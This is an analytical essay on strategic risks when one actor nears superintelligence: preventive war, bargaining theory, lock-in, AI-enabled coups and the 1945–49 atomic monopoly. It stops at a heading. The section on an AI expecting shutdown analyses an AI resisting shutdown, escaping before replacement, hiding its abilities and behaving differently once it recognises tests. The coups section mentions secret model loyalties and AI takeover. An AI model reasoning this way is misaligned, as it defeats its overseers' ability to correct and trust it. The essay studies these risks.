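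All of this would be hard to sustain. As algorithms improve, the same result takes fewer chips, so the first actor would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. A treaty would also require countries to show that they had no secret project. Patell and Guest discuss the reverse case, in which the United States tries to convince its adversaries that it has no hidden AI systems. They think this might require invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Foreign inspectors in China would have the same difficulty, probably with less government cooperation.

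If the first actor succeeded, it would no longer have to fear an equal, but a project it had overlooked could still surprise it. Its rivals' existing nuclear weapons would also be as dangerous as before. It would have to act again whenever another actor came close to superintelligence, which may make a war to keep a monopoly more likely than a war to prevent one.

Rivals would keep their governments and armies and might get excellent medicine, but they could never become the first actor's equals and would always have to rely on its goodwill. Most countries have accepted something similar with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and almost every other country has promised not to become one. But China and Russia are among the five, so they would be giving up a privilege they are used to.

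### How long would the lead last?

All of this is much easier with a long lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate covers only released models, and the ones companies use internally may be further ahead. Seven months is not long to redesign a country's defences at today's pace, but if AI made research ten times faster, the leader would do nearly six years' work before its rival reached the same point.

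Theft could shorten the lead to days. An expensive training run produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which fit on ordinary storage drives. A thief who copied them would not have to train anything, but would still need chips to run the model and would fall behind again without stealing its successor.

A leader that kept its secrets might not have to sabotage anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster than everybody else, without aggression and without breaking any international norms. Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and if two of them grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them stays the same. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more workers by building more chips and robots, and these would produce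 more output. Growth might then get faster as the economy got bigger. The essay models this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Suppose that one economy is twice the size of another and starts out growing at 5% a year, which means that the smaller one starts at 2.5%. After ten years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller, after fifteen years it is five times the size, and after nineteen years it is 21 times the size. In year 20 the formula gives an infinite economy, so it obviously stops describing anything real before then, but a small lead could become enormous while it holds.

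Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other three quarters traded freely with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. So a country needs more than half of world output before it can do this alone. Forethought thinks the United States could get there by leading in AI, since a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A country that stopped trading would be worse off at first, because no country can make advanced chips by itself, but it would soon make up the loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster.

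The most serious obstacle is that followers can copy the leader. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, one published graph made similar systems much easier to build, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The leader's own companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so an American superintelligence would make the most money by telling workers in places like Germany how to build better robots in their own factories, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. The essay concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading.

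One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would soon become less of a problem, because once AIs have replaced the human researchers, no person would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. With a big enough head start, even a small country could then outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good answer to spying, but it doesn't address the German factories, because the leader's companies would be exporting the technology on purpose.

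A single company would have an even harder time. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. The company's machinery would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in nine months, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Its government would also have to let this happen. Forethought considers this unlikely, though more plausible than it first appears.

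Faster growth might give only a temporary advantage, because the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. The leader could make its advantage permanent by going into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead. Its rivals could therefore lose everything that matters without anyone being attacked, and there might be no particular moment when they had good grounds to object.

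### Controlling the world

A singleton would have no independent rivals to stay ahead of. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, keeping that position would require overwhelming military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as the institution wanted. It would also have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

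At the extreme, the first actor could assign each person an AI to watch them all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to $7 trillion a year, and computing prices have sometimes fallen by more than that within a decade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

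They also note that a government nobody can overthrow could still let its citizens vote. So control of the world need not mean tyranny, but everyone outside the controlling group would be free only as long as that group allowed it.

#### Threats from inside

By this point, the greatest danger to the first actor might come from its own people. Coups have always needed accomplices, and the Soviet hardliners' coup of August 1991 collapsed after an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. But AI soldiers and officials would do whatever the person controlling them wanted.

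In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AIs that obey the leader instead of the law. An engineer or executive could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later uses. Or a few people at a company or in a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. Each security measure discussed so far makes some of these routes easier, because it concentrates power in fewer systems and gives their owner a reason to keep them secret.

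A person who took power this way might not keep it for long. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a misaligned AI, one that does not share its user's aims, could very easily seize power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems with the coup and could not easily have other people check them.

A coup in the leading country could also make things worse for other countries. According to Forethought, a democracy would find it hard to stop its companies from selling AI to the world, and many of its citizens would dislike the idea of dominating other democracies. A small group that had just seized the government would face fewer such obstacles to dominating other countries. Rivals therefore have to worry about who might be running the leading country in five years as well as who is running it now.

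### One superintelligence or many?

Scholars have long disagreed about whether a singleton would be worse for humanity than several coexisting superintelligences. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad depending on its values, and that it could at least end wars and arms races. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences, and they are writing about AIs that nobody controls.

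Suppose one in ten superintelligences shares human values. If a single one takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are a thousand, around a hundred will share our values, and humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But the thousand might fight each other, and humans would die in the crossfire. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, it might be better to have only one superintelligence.

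Their argument also depends on the thousand AIs turning out well or badly independently of each other. If they were copies of the same model, or had all been trained by the same method, they might all have the same fault, and a thousand would be no safer than one. A hundred friendly AIs also might not be able to withstand nine hundred others.

If people stay in control of their AIs, the question is more familiar. Most governments would rather live among several powers than under somebody else's world government, and many would most like to run one themselves. The leader and its rivals could therefore disagree on the question even if they agreed on all the facts.

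### The very long run

Some actors might want security for thousands of years. *What is lock-in* explains that Jess Riedel connects this to Bostrom's idea that an AGI singleton with unchanging values locks those values in. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution could last for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

The paper argues that this is possible because each of the usual reasons why regimes end could disappear. It still sounds absurd given how long past governments have lasted. The Aztec empire survived for about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. But a world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal AI soldiers wouldn't mutiny. AI officials wouldn't grow old, so there would be no succession to fight over. This may matter less than we might think, since one analysis suggests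 that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they did not age. New technology has often changed what people value, but an already dominant power could probably cope with this or slow the technology down.

The institution would also have to keep its own AIs' values from changing. It could store an untouched copy of the original system and consult it on important decisions, or poll many copies with different experiences and go with the majority. If it was worried enough, it could forbid the kinds of thinking that might lead its AIs to new values.

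Natural disasters would be a minor problem. The paper cites an estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century. At that rate, a civilisation would last about a million years on average. An AI civilisation could last longer because it could survive without sunlight after an asteroid strike. In a few billion years, it would have to leave the Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

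The paper's list of things that could still end such an institution includes aliens with comparable power, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and a catastrophe affecting the whole universe. There are also more ordinary dangers. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably loyal, and its values might drift in unforeseen ways. A single computer attack could also do more damage in a world that depended on one system than in a world with many. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they assume it starts with uncontested dominance, which rivals would be trying to prevent.

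They do give one reason why people with modest ambitions might start trying to guarantee their survival. If AI made history move a hundred times faster, a century's worth of wars and revolutions could happen in a single year. A ruler who only wanted to die peacefully in office would then need a far more stable world than any ruler has ever had. Once he had achieved that much stability, adding more might take little extra effort.

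### Could a secure first actor leave others alone?

Rivals might not mind this much if they expected to be treated well. In February 2026, Patell and Guest gave the name "trampling" to the worst treatment rivals could expect, in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. Survival here means the survival of the state, so a country could be trampled without anyone dying if it lost its independence under threat. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the United States would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. But they think foreign governments might still fear trampling and act on that fear.

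There is a good argument that a truly secure power would not bother to dispossess or tyrannize everyone else. If the first actor could use all the energy of the sun, it could leave the Earth's share to others and give up less than a billionth of the total. If its economy were a hundred times the size of today's world economy, it could give away 1% of its income and double what the rest of humanity now lives on. Patell and Guest also mention the downside of ruling as a tyrant when the United States could out-innovate its adversaries and be admired for it.

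The argument seems right about wealth. The first actor would have little reason to rob anyone, and most human holders would probably enjoy being generous. But it has much more to lose from other people's freedom to build a superintelligence than from their share of the sunlight. It could give the whole world food, medicine and energy and still insist on inspecting every data centre. Whether it could safely leave others alone depends again on whether its defences would hold against an equal. If it wasn't sure they would, its rivals could expect to be rich but permanently supervised.

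Some countries would accept that. Luxembourg has long been unable to defend itself against its neighbours and does very well. A great power is likely to see it differently, because it would be giving up its independence for a promise that different people might have to keep. The American president who had to decide whether to trample China might be someone nobody in Beijing had met. Patell and Guest point out that governments change personnel, people change their aims, and nobody in government has ever held this much power.

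## Why might rivals strike early rather than wait?

A great power that expected to end up rich but permanently supervised might accept that, because a war against a nuclear-armed leader could leave it far worse off. Premise 6 is that striking early can still look better than waiting. The bargaining theory of war, which political scientists developed to explain why states fight, offers the best account of how that could happen. The leader and the rival are therefore states here, although much of the theory also applies to people facing an AI.

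### Why fight when a deal would be cheaper?

Suppose two sisters inherit a house worth $400,000 and both want it. Each has an even chance of winning in court and would pay $50,000 in legal fees, so a lawsuit is worth $150,000 to each on average. If they sell the house and split the money evenly, each gets $200,000. Any split that gives both more than $150,000 is better for both than going to court.

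War is wasteful, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states don't settle their disputes before fighting. He thought most of the usual explanations skipped this question. For example, realists say wars happen because no world government prevents them, but its absence doesn't obviously prevent states from making a deal. Fearon found two convincing answers. The two sides may disagree about who would win, because each knows things the other doesn't, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

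His example of a disagreement comes from the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost certain of winning. Japan knew how much its army had improved but couldn't correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

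Disagreements like this could be common in a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its networks. The enemy could prove the break-in only by showing its victim what to repair.

Rivals could in principle bargain over superintelligence even though only one of them can be first. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that an indivisible prize does not by itself rule out a deal. Two evenly matched states could toss a coin for the right to build the system, which would give each the same chance of winning it as a war would, without the destruction. But the loser would still have its weapons and could attack anyway, so the difficulty is whether either state would keep the deal.

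### The promise the leader cannot make

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and offers China a third of everything it produces, forever, in return for being left alone. Both countries might prefer this to a war, but there is a commitment problem, because China would have to rely on the promise after losing the means to enforce it.

People usually solve such problems with courts or repeated dealings. A customer can sue a supplier who cheats, and can take next year's order elsewhere. There is no court above the United States and China, and Fearon notes that repeated dealings don't help when the cheated party may be eliminated and so unable to retaliate. A first actor with a decisive strategic advantage also wouldn't need its rival's goodwill.

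Rivals might strike early even if the leader is neither greedy nor dishonest. In Fearon's model, the two sides understand each other's aims perfectly and would both prefer to avoid war, but the leader's demands will grow with its power. Similarly, an employee who suddenly gets a much better job offer is likely to ask for a raise, even if she likes her boss.

A rival might strike early even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about what a more powerful Russia could get away with in the Balkans. China might similarly expect to lose a series of disputes with the United States over Taiwan, trade or the use of AI, even if the United States never attacked.

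The rival has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later, however hopeless the war, the leader would gain nothing by making new demands, and the rival would not need to fight now. But the leader knows that when the time came, the rival would rather give in than lose a war.

### A worked example

A rival, R, and a leader, L, compete for a prize worth 1 in every period, such as influence over world affairs. Both value a gain next period at *d* times the same gain now. If *d* = 0.9, the present period accounts for 10% of the prize's total value, and later periods make up the rest.

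R would win a war now with probability *p* and a war later with probability *q*. The winner keeps the whole prize permanently, but the war reduces R's payoff by c_R and L's by c_L in every period.

- If R fights now, it gets *p* − c_R per period on average.
- If R waits, L can give it at most the whole prize for the present period, which contributes 1 − *d* to R's average.
- From the next period on, L could get 1 − *q* − c_L by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most *q* + c_L for R, which contributes *d*(*q* + c_L).

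No deal that L would keep can prevent a war if

*p* − c_R > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*q* + c_L)

This is a special case of a condition Powell derives for many kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

The example below shows how the condition works, using the invented values *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and c_L = 0.05.

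| Situation | *q* | c_R | R's value from fighting now | The most L can credibly offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | War |
| Mild shift in power | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | A deal exists |
| Large shift, ruinous war | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.19 | A deal exists |

With these costs, war becomes unavoidable only if R's chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to below about 28%. Ordinary economic growth rarely changes the balance that much in a short time, but a decisive strategic advantage would. In the ruinous war case, R keeps the peace because fighting would be even worse than accepting what L offers. This may be the most realistic row in the table if R is a nuclear power that expects retaliation.

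The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. If R's chance fell from 50% to 5% in four equal steps instead of one, L could barely keep the peace by handing over the whole prize in each of the four periods before the fall was complete. With three steps, even that would not be enough. A slow takeoff gives the leader time to compensate its rival as it rises, while in an intelligence explosion it can offer only promises.

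Patience makes war more likely. If R valued the next period only half as much as the present one (*d* = 0.5), L's best offer in the first row would rise to 0.55 and R would accept it. Immediate benefits can satisfy a ruler who cares mainly about the next few years more easily than one who thinks about his country's position in fifty years.

The model overstates the value of attacking early by assuming that the winner of a war keeps the prize permanently. A strike on a few data centres would only delay the leader. Suppose a strike let R keep half the prize for some extra periods before power shifted anyway, and R lost as much from the strike as from the war in the first row. The delay would have to last at least seven periods for the strike to be worth more to R than L's best offer. With smaller losses, a shorter delay could be enough, so a rival might well prefer sabotage to war.

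### When the rival is not sure

In the table, R knows exactly what is coming, which no real government would. If there is no shift and R's chances stay at 0.5, the most L can offer is 0.595. If R is unsure whether there will be no shift or the large shift in the first row, waiting is worth between 0.19 and 0.595 to R. Waiting becomes worse than fighting, which is worth 0.40, once R believes the large shift is more than about 48% likely.

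This threshold is sensitive to R's losses from war, c_R. If c_R rises from 0.10 to 0.20, R has to be about 73% sure before it attacks, and if c_R rises above 0.31, R won't attack even if it is certain.

The threshold also depends on how R expects L to behave. The 48% threshold applies if L always offers as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state leaves the other side just enough to stop it from fighting. If R expects that treatment from the next period on, it should attack once it is about 17% sure. A rival that expects a generous leader therefore needs to be much surer before attacking than one that expects a ruthless leader, even if both agree about what the technology will do.

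#### Hidden projects

In the example, neither country chooses the shift in power. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in military power, and that this changes what we should expect.

If R can see everything L does, the threat of war may keep the peace. L knows that R will attack if L starts a project that would bring about the large shift. A war now would be worth only 0.45 to L, so if L already has half of the prize, it does better to keep that half than to start the project.

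If R can't see what L is doing, L may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a *fait accompli*. R knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. If R never attacked without proof, L would build in secret, but if L could be relied on never to build in secret, R would have no reason to attack, so neither side can follow a simple rule. Tax enforcement has a similar problem, so some people cheat and some honest people get audited. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

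AI falls between the two cases. Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, but not what the company is training inside it or how well the training is going. The threat of war may also be less effective against AI development than against a secret weapons programme, because a country that gave up advanced AI would lose medicine, software and much of its economy as well as the military advantage. A country's companies would probably keep building data centres even if its government didn't want to threaten anyone.

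Powell explains why better information might not prevent a war. If two states really are better off fighting than accepting any deal the other would keep, then the more they learn about each other, the more likely war becomes. A rival that is 30% sure of a large shift in power might wait, and then attack when its spies steal a report proving that the project works.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

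The same reasoning applies after superintelligence exists, except that the first actor now expects to become weaker, because a rival is about to catch up. Suppose the first actor would win a war today with probability 0.95, but only with probability 0.5 once its rival also has a superintelligence. If war costs the first actor 0.05 and the rival 0.10, fighting now is worth 0.90 to the first actor. The most the rival can credibly offer is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.64, which is less than 0.90, so the result is again war.

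The first actor would also need less certainty than R before attacking. If its advantage would otherwise last, it should attack once it is about 28% sure that the rival will catch up, compared with 48% for R in the earlier example. The 28% is again only illustrative, but even a moderate risk of losing its lead can justify an attack, because the first actor has so much to lose and is so likely to win.

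Powell describes another reason why the first actor might fight. Some states attack because deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. A first actor might have to inspect the world's data centres and keep improving its defences for decades. If it thought a short war could spare it that work, it might prefer war even if the balance of power was not about to change.

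A very powerful first actor might not need to fight, though, because its rival would know it was going to lose and could give up its project instead. As in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case, this works if the first actor can see that the project has stopped. If it can't, it may attack even if the rival truthfully says it has stopped.

#### What RAND's analysts concluded

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct attempt to apply this theory to AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a later version. Burdette and Demelash write about AGI, not superintelligence, and examine whether states might go to war to gain its benefits or deny them to a rival. Their framework has four main variables, most of which have close counterparts in the worked example.

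The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size and speed. Burdette and Demelash also consider how well the available kinds of attack would work and how much they would cost. Their last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because it will attack or because it will make excessive demands once it is stronger. This has much the same effect as whether L is generous or ruthless. In the example with the large shift, R would rather wait if it trusted L to leave it at least a third of the prize in future, even though L could take nearly everything.

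One paper considers three scenarios for how preventive pressures could lead to war and judges war unlikely. But it suggests that a preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

The worked example suggests several reasons for this difference. Before AGI exists, a rival can only forecast what the technology will do, and it would have to attack a country whose forces are intact and may be as strong as its own. A country that has AGI knows what the technology can do, and can use it to attack and to limit the damage from any retaliation. But a country with a monopoly has more time and more peaceful options than a rival about to fall behind for good, so its leaders could decide that war is unnecessary.

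The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. The main difference is that it compares the likelihood of "preventive attacks", while the working paper compared the likelihood of preventive war. This fits AI better because a missile strike or a raid on one data centre would not necessarily start a war.

In the RAND version, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk of an early strike is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. The risk falls if the technology spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, since countries that are behind can then hope to catch up. RAND also recommends spreading out and hardening data centres so that attacks on them are less likely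 to succeed, which would lower *p* in the example.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. If powerful AI is coming, leaders ought to understand what it could do, but understanding it might make them more willing to attack. This seems right, but keeping leaders ignorant would also be dangerous, because they could learn the truth suddenly during a crisis, with no time to work out an agreement.

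There is a little evidence that believing in a first-mover advantage affects what people recommend. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the American government on how to respond to a newly developed AGI. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Predd, Chessen and Smith report that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A more aggressive response is not necessarily an attack, and people may behave differently when real cities are at risk.

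*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, also starts from Fearon's paper but is less optimistic than Burdette and Demelash. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. The theory can support either view because it explains which beliefs would make leaders attack, but not how likely leaders are to hold them.

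This explanation is also hard to test. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that researchers need to measure how leaders expected power to change, but most data record only how it actually changed. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon himself doubted that fear of Russia's growth was enough to cause the war of 1914. He thought this fear made Berlin more willing to take risks, which other problems then turned into a war.

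### Fear of being hit first

A rival might strike early because it expects the other side to become much stronger, but an advantage for whoever attacks first can also cause a war, even if the two sides are evenly matched and expect to stay that way. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust a truce without a sheriff to enforce it.

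Suppose two equal states are dividing a prize, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. If each has a 60% chance of winning when it attacks first, attacking is worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 54% of the prize. Each would then need at least 54% to keep the peace, but two such shares add up to more than the whole prize. If the chance of winning were 55%, each would need only 49.5%, and an even split would keep the peace.

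Powell shows that this is the same problem as before. A state that decides not to attack gives the other side a chance to go first, so the balance of power immediately shifts against it. The same could happen in the last weeks of a superintelligence project. If two countries each had AI systems that could disable the other's command networks, a government that waited another day might lose the ability to give orders to its own forces.

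In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a subtler danger, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to shoot, and the man may shoot because he knows the burglar may be thinking this. Unlike the gunslingers, who want to kill each other if they can do it safely, these two may end up dead even though neither wants to kill the other.

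Fear of attack can grow step by step. Suppose two governments each think there is a one in ten chance that the other is reckless enough to attack whatever happens. A very nervous government might attack first at that level of risk. Once each side allows for the possibility that the other is very nervous, it might put the risk at about two in ten, which could be enough to make a slightly calmer government attack, and so on. But if every government that isn't reckless would attack only when it thought the chance of being attacked was at least even, the estimate would stay at one in ten.

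How serious this spiral is remains disputed. Powell argued in 1989 that it does not exist between rational adversaries. Fearon thought that if two states both wanted peace and only needed to coordinate, they could easily do so by talking. He also found that even in July 1914, when many European leaders had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, they did not reason that somebody was bound to attack sooner or later. After all, they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years.

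That last argument is less reassuring for superintelligence, because nobody would have years of experience living with it. The spiral also requires only some doubt about whether the other side is rational and well informed, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Talking would still help, but less so if each side suspected that the other's AI had written the reassuring messages to gain time.

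### Humans and an AI that expects to be shut down

A company and its AI system might be in the same position as Schelling's two armed men. The company fears that the AI will resist being switched off, and the AI expects the company to switch it off because of that fear. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory to conflicts between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities, and argues that both of Fearon's problems would be especially likely in such conflicts.

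People find it hard to measure what an AI can do and harder to understand how it makes decisions. Goldstein adds that AIs and humans analyse information differently, so they might disagree about who would win even with the same facts. It is also hard to see how either could trust the other's promises. An AI can't take its developer to court, and the developer could retrain it to have different goals. The developer can't be sure that the AI is sincere, or that a more capable version would keep its promise.

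In a conflict between states, usually only one side thinks waiting will weaken its position, but in a conflict between people and an AI, both sides could think so. People may want to act while they can still switch the system off, because they expect AIs to become more powerful. The AI may expect a newer model to replace it next month, which would make today its best opportunity to escape. They can't both be right about who will have the advantage next month, but both might act before finding out.

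In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Goldstein describe the relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. This is closer to Fearon's gunslingers than to Schelling's burglar. They propose giving AIs basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from trading than from fighting.

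If the conflict is more like Schelling's, a lot depends on what the AI expects. If an AI wants to keep working and has a 5% chance of escaping, it loses nothing by trying when it is certain to be shut down anyway. But if it has an 80% chance of being left running as long as it behaves, trying to escape would mean giving up that chance for a 5% one. So a company that responds to every sign of resistance by making shutdown more likely could produce the behaviour it fears. The AI might also hide its abilities to avoid alarming anyone, and discovering this would alarm the company even more.

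None of this happens if the AI doesn't mind being shut down. A company could also make shutdown less threatening by saving a copy of the system to run again later, though that wouldn't help if the AI had urgent work to finish.

Companies can put copies of the same AI in thousands of simulated situations and see which ones make it resist, which states can't do with their rivals. If the AI behaves well in all of them, the company has less reason to be afraid. But an AI that has learned to recognise tests may behave differently outside them, and more convincing simulations make it harder for the AI to believe a real promise.

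## What happened when earlier powers gained, or neared, a decisive weapon?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, making it the closest historical parallel to a first actor. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb too. According to the bargaining model, this gave them a strong reason to attack while only they had the weapon. They did not attack, but whether that is reassuring about a first actor with superintelligence depends on their reasons.

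### The American monopoly

For most of those four years the United States had very few bombs. The official count below comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher count is from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Official count | Higher count | Official total yield (megatons) |
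|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The two series differ by a factor of two in some years, but both show a tiny arsenal until 1948 and rapid growth afterward. The entire 1949 stockpile had less explosive power than some single hydrogen bombs of the 1950s. The U.S. stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

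The United States first tried to keep its nuclear monopoly without fighting. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland scholar's study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes a US attempt to buy up the world's known uranium. The attempt failed because the Soviet Union found uranium at home and in Czechoslovakia.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Every country, including the United States, would give up atomic weapons, and an international body would control nuclear industry everywhere. Stalin refused. He had started his own bomb programme in 1943, and he probably did not want foreign managers working inside a closed country. The plan also put the Soviets at a disadvantage, because only the Americans had ever built a bomb and they would probably win the race to build the next one if the agreement collapsed.

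The Americans came to have the opposite worry. *NSC 68*, the 1950 National Security Council paper that shaped American strategy for the early Cold War, warned that atomic disarmament would weaken the United States more than the Soviet Union. Moscow could sign, keep its large army, and use it against Western Europe once the bombs were gone. So each government suspected that the deal would leave it weaker if the other cheated.

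Some people, including Winston Churchill, who was then out of office, wanted to use force against the Soviet Union. General Orval Anderson, who ran the Air War College, gave lectures and invited speakers in favour of attacking before the Soviets had a bomb. The Office of Net Assessment study lists Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, and the mathematician John von Neumann among others who occasionally made the argument, but concludes that hardly anyone in power took them seriously. Gentile, writing about postwar military planning, however, found that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced plans, but that leaders were cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Both accounts could be right, since officers can plan for a war even if no president intends to start it.

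#### What did Bertrand Russell propose?

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later helped lead the campaign against nuclear weapons, wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. Scholars still argue about whether that amounts to advocating preventive war.

According to Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, whether Russell was recommending a bluff or a war depends on whether he expected Moscow to give in. From 1945 to 1947 his public statements were mostly optimistic that it would. After the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in early 1948, he declined to guess. That May he told Walter Marseille in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Marseille published the letter six years later, embarrassing Russell, who said he had forgotten it.

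Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends Russell more firmly. Blitz reads the threat as a way to prevent war and bring about a world government, and says Russell dropped it when circumstances changed. He contrasts Russell with Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government but would have founded it without the Russians and let them join later. In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Lackey stands by his view that Russell called for preventive war. He had argued earlier that making war conditional on an ultimatum hardly matters if the ultimatum demands that a state surrender its sovereignty. Perkins objected that Russell was asking Moscow to give up only the right to arm itself and make war, not its system of government.

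Perkins and Blitz seem right about most of the public record, but the Marseille letter is hard to reconcile with their reading. The distinction also matters more for Russell's reputation than it would have for Stalin, who would have had to let in the inspectors or fight either way. Russell admitted in 1959 that a government cannot make such a threat unless it is ready to carry it out.

#### The official answer

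President Truman never issued an ultimatum. His government gave its fullest written answer to the advocates of war in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper written after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. *NSC 68* accepted that the United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but estimated that this would not make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. The Americans would then face a long war to free countries that the fighting had ruined. Even after a victory, many people at home and abroad would doubt that the war had been just, which would make it hard to build a stable peace.

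NSC 68 rejected preventive war but accepted preemption. If a Soviet attack was on its way or about to start, the United States should try to strike before it landed. The government rejected preventive war even though the paper predicted that the American position could become disastrous by 1954, the sort of forecast that the bargaining model associates with war. NSC 68 recommended a large military build-up instead.

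In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that fear of losing nuclear superiority shaped American policy from 1949 to 1954, and that officials discussed preventive war more seriously than historians had realised. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that a permanent arms race might force the government to consider starting a war at the best moment, for the sake of future generations. Most historians think Eisenhower eventually rejected preventive war. A discussion of Trachtenberg's work by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, links his argument to his broader view that the military balance is central to foreign policy.

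### Why did the United States hold back?

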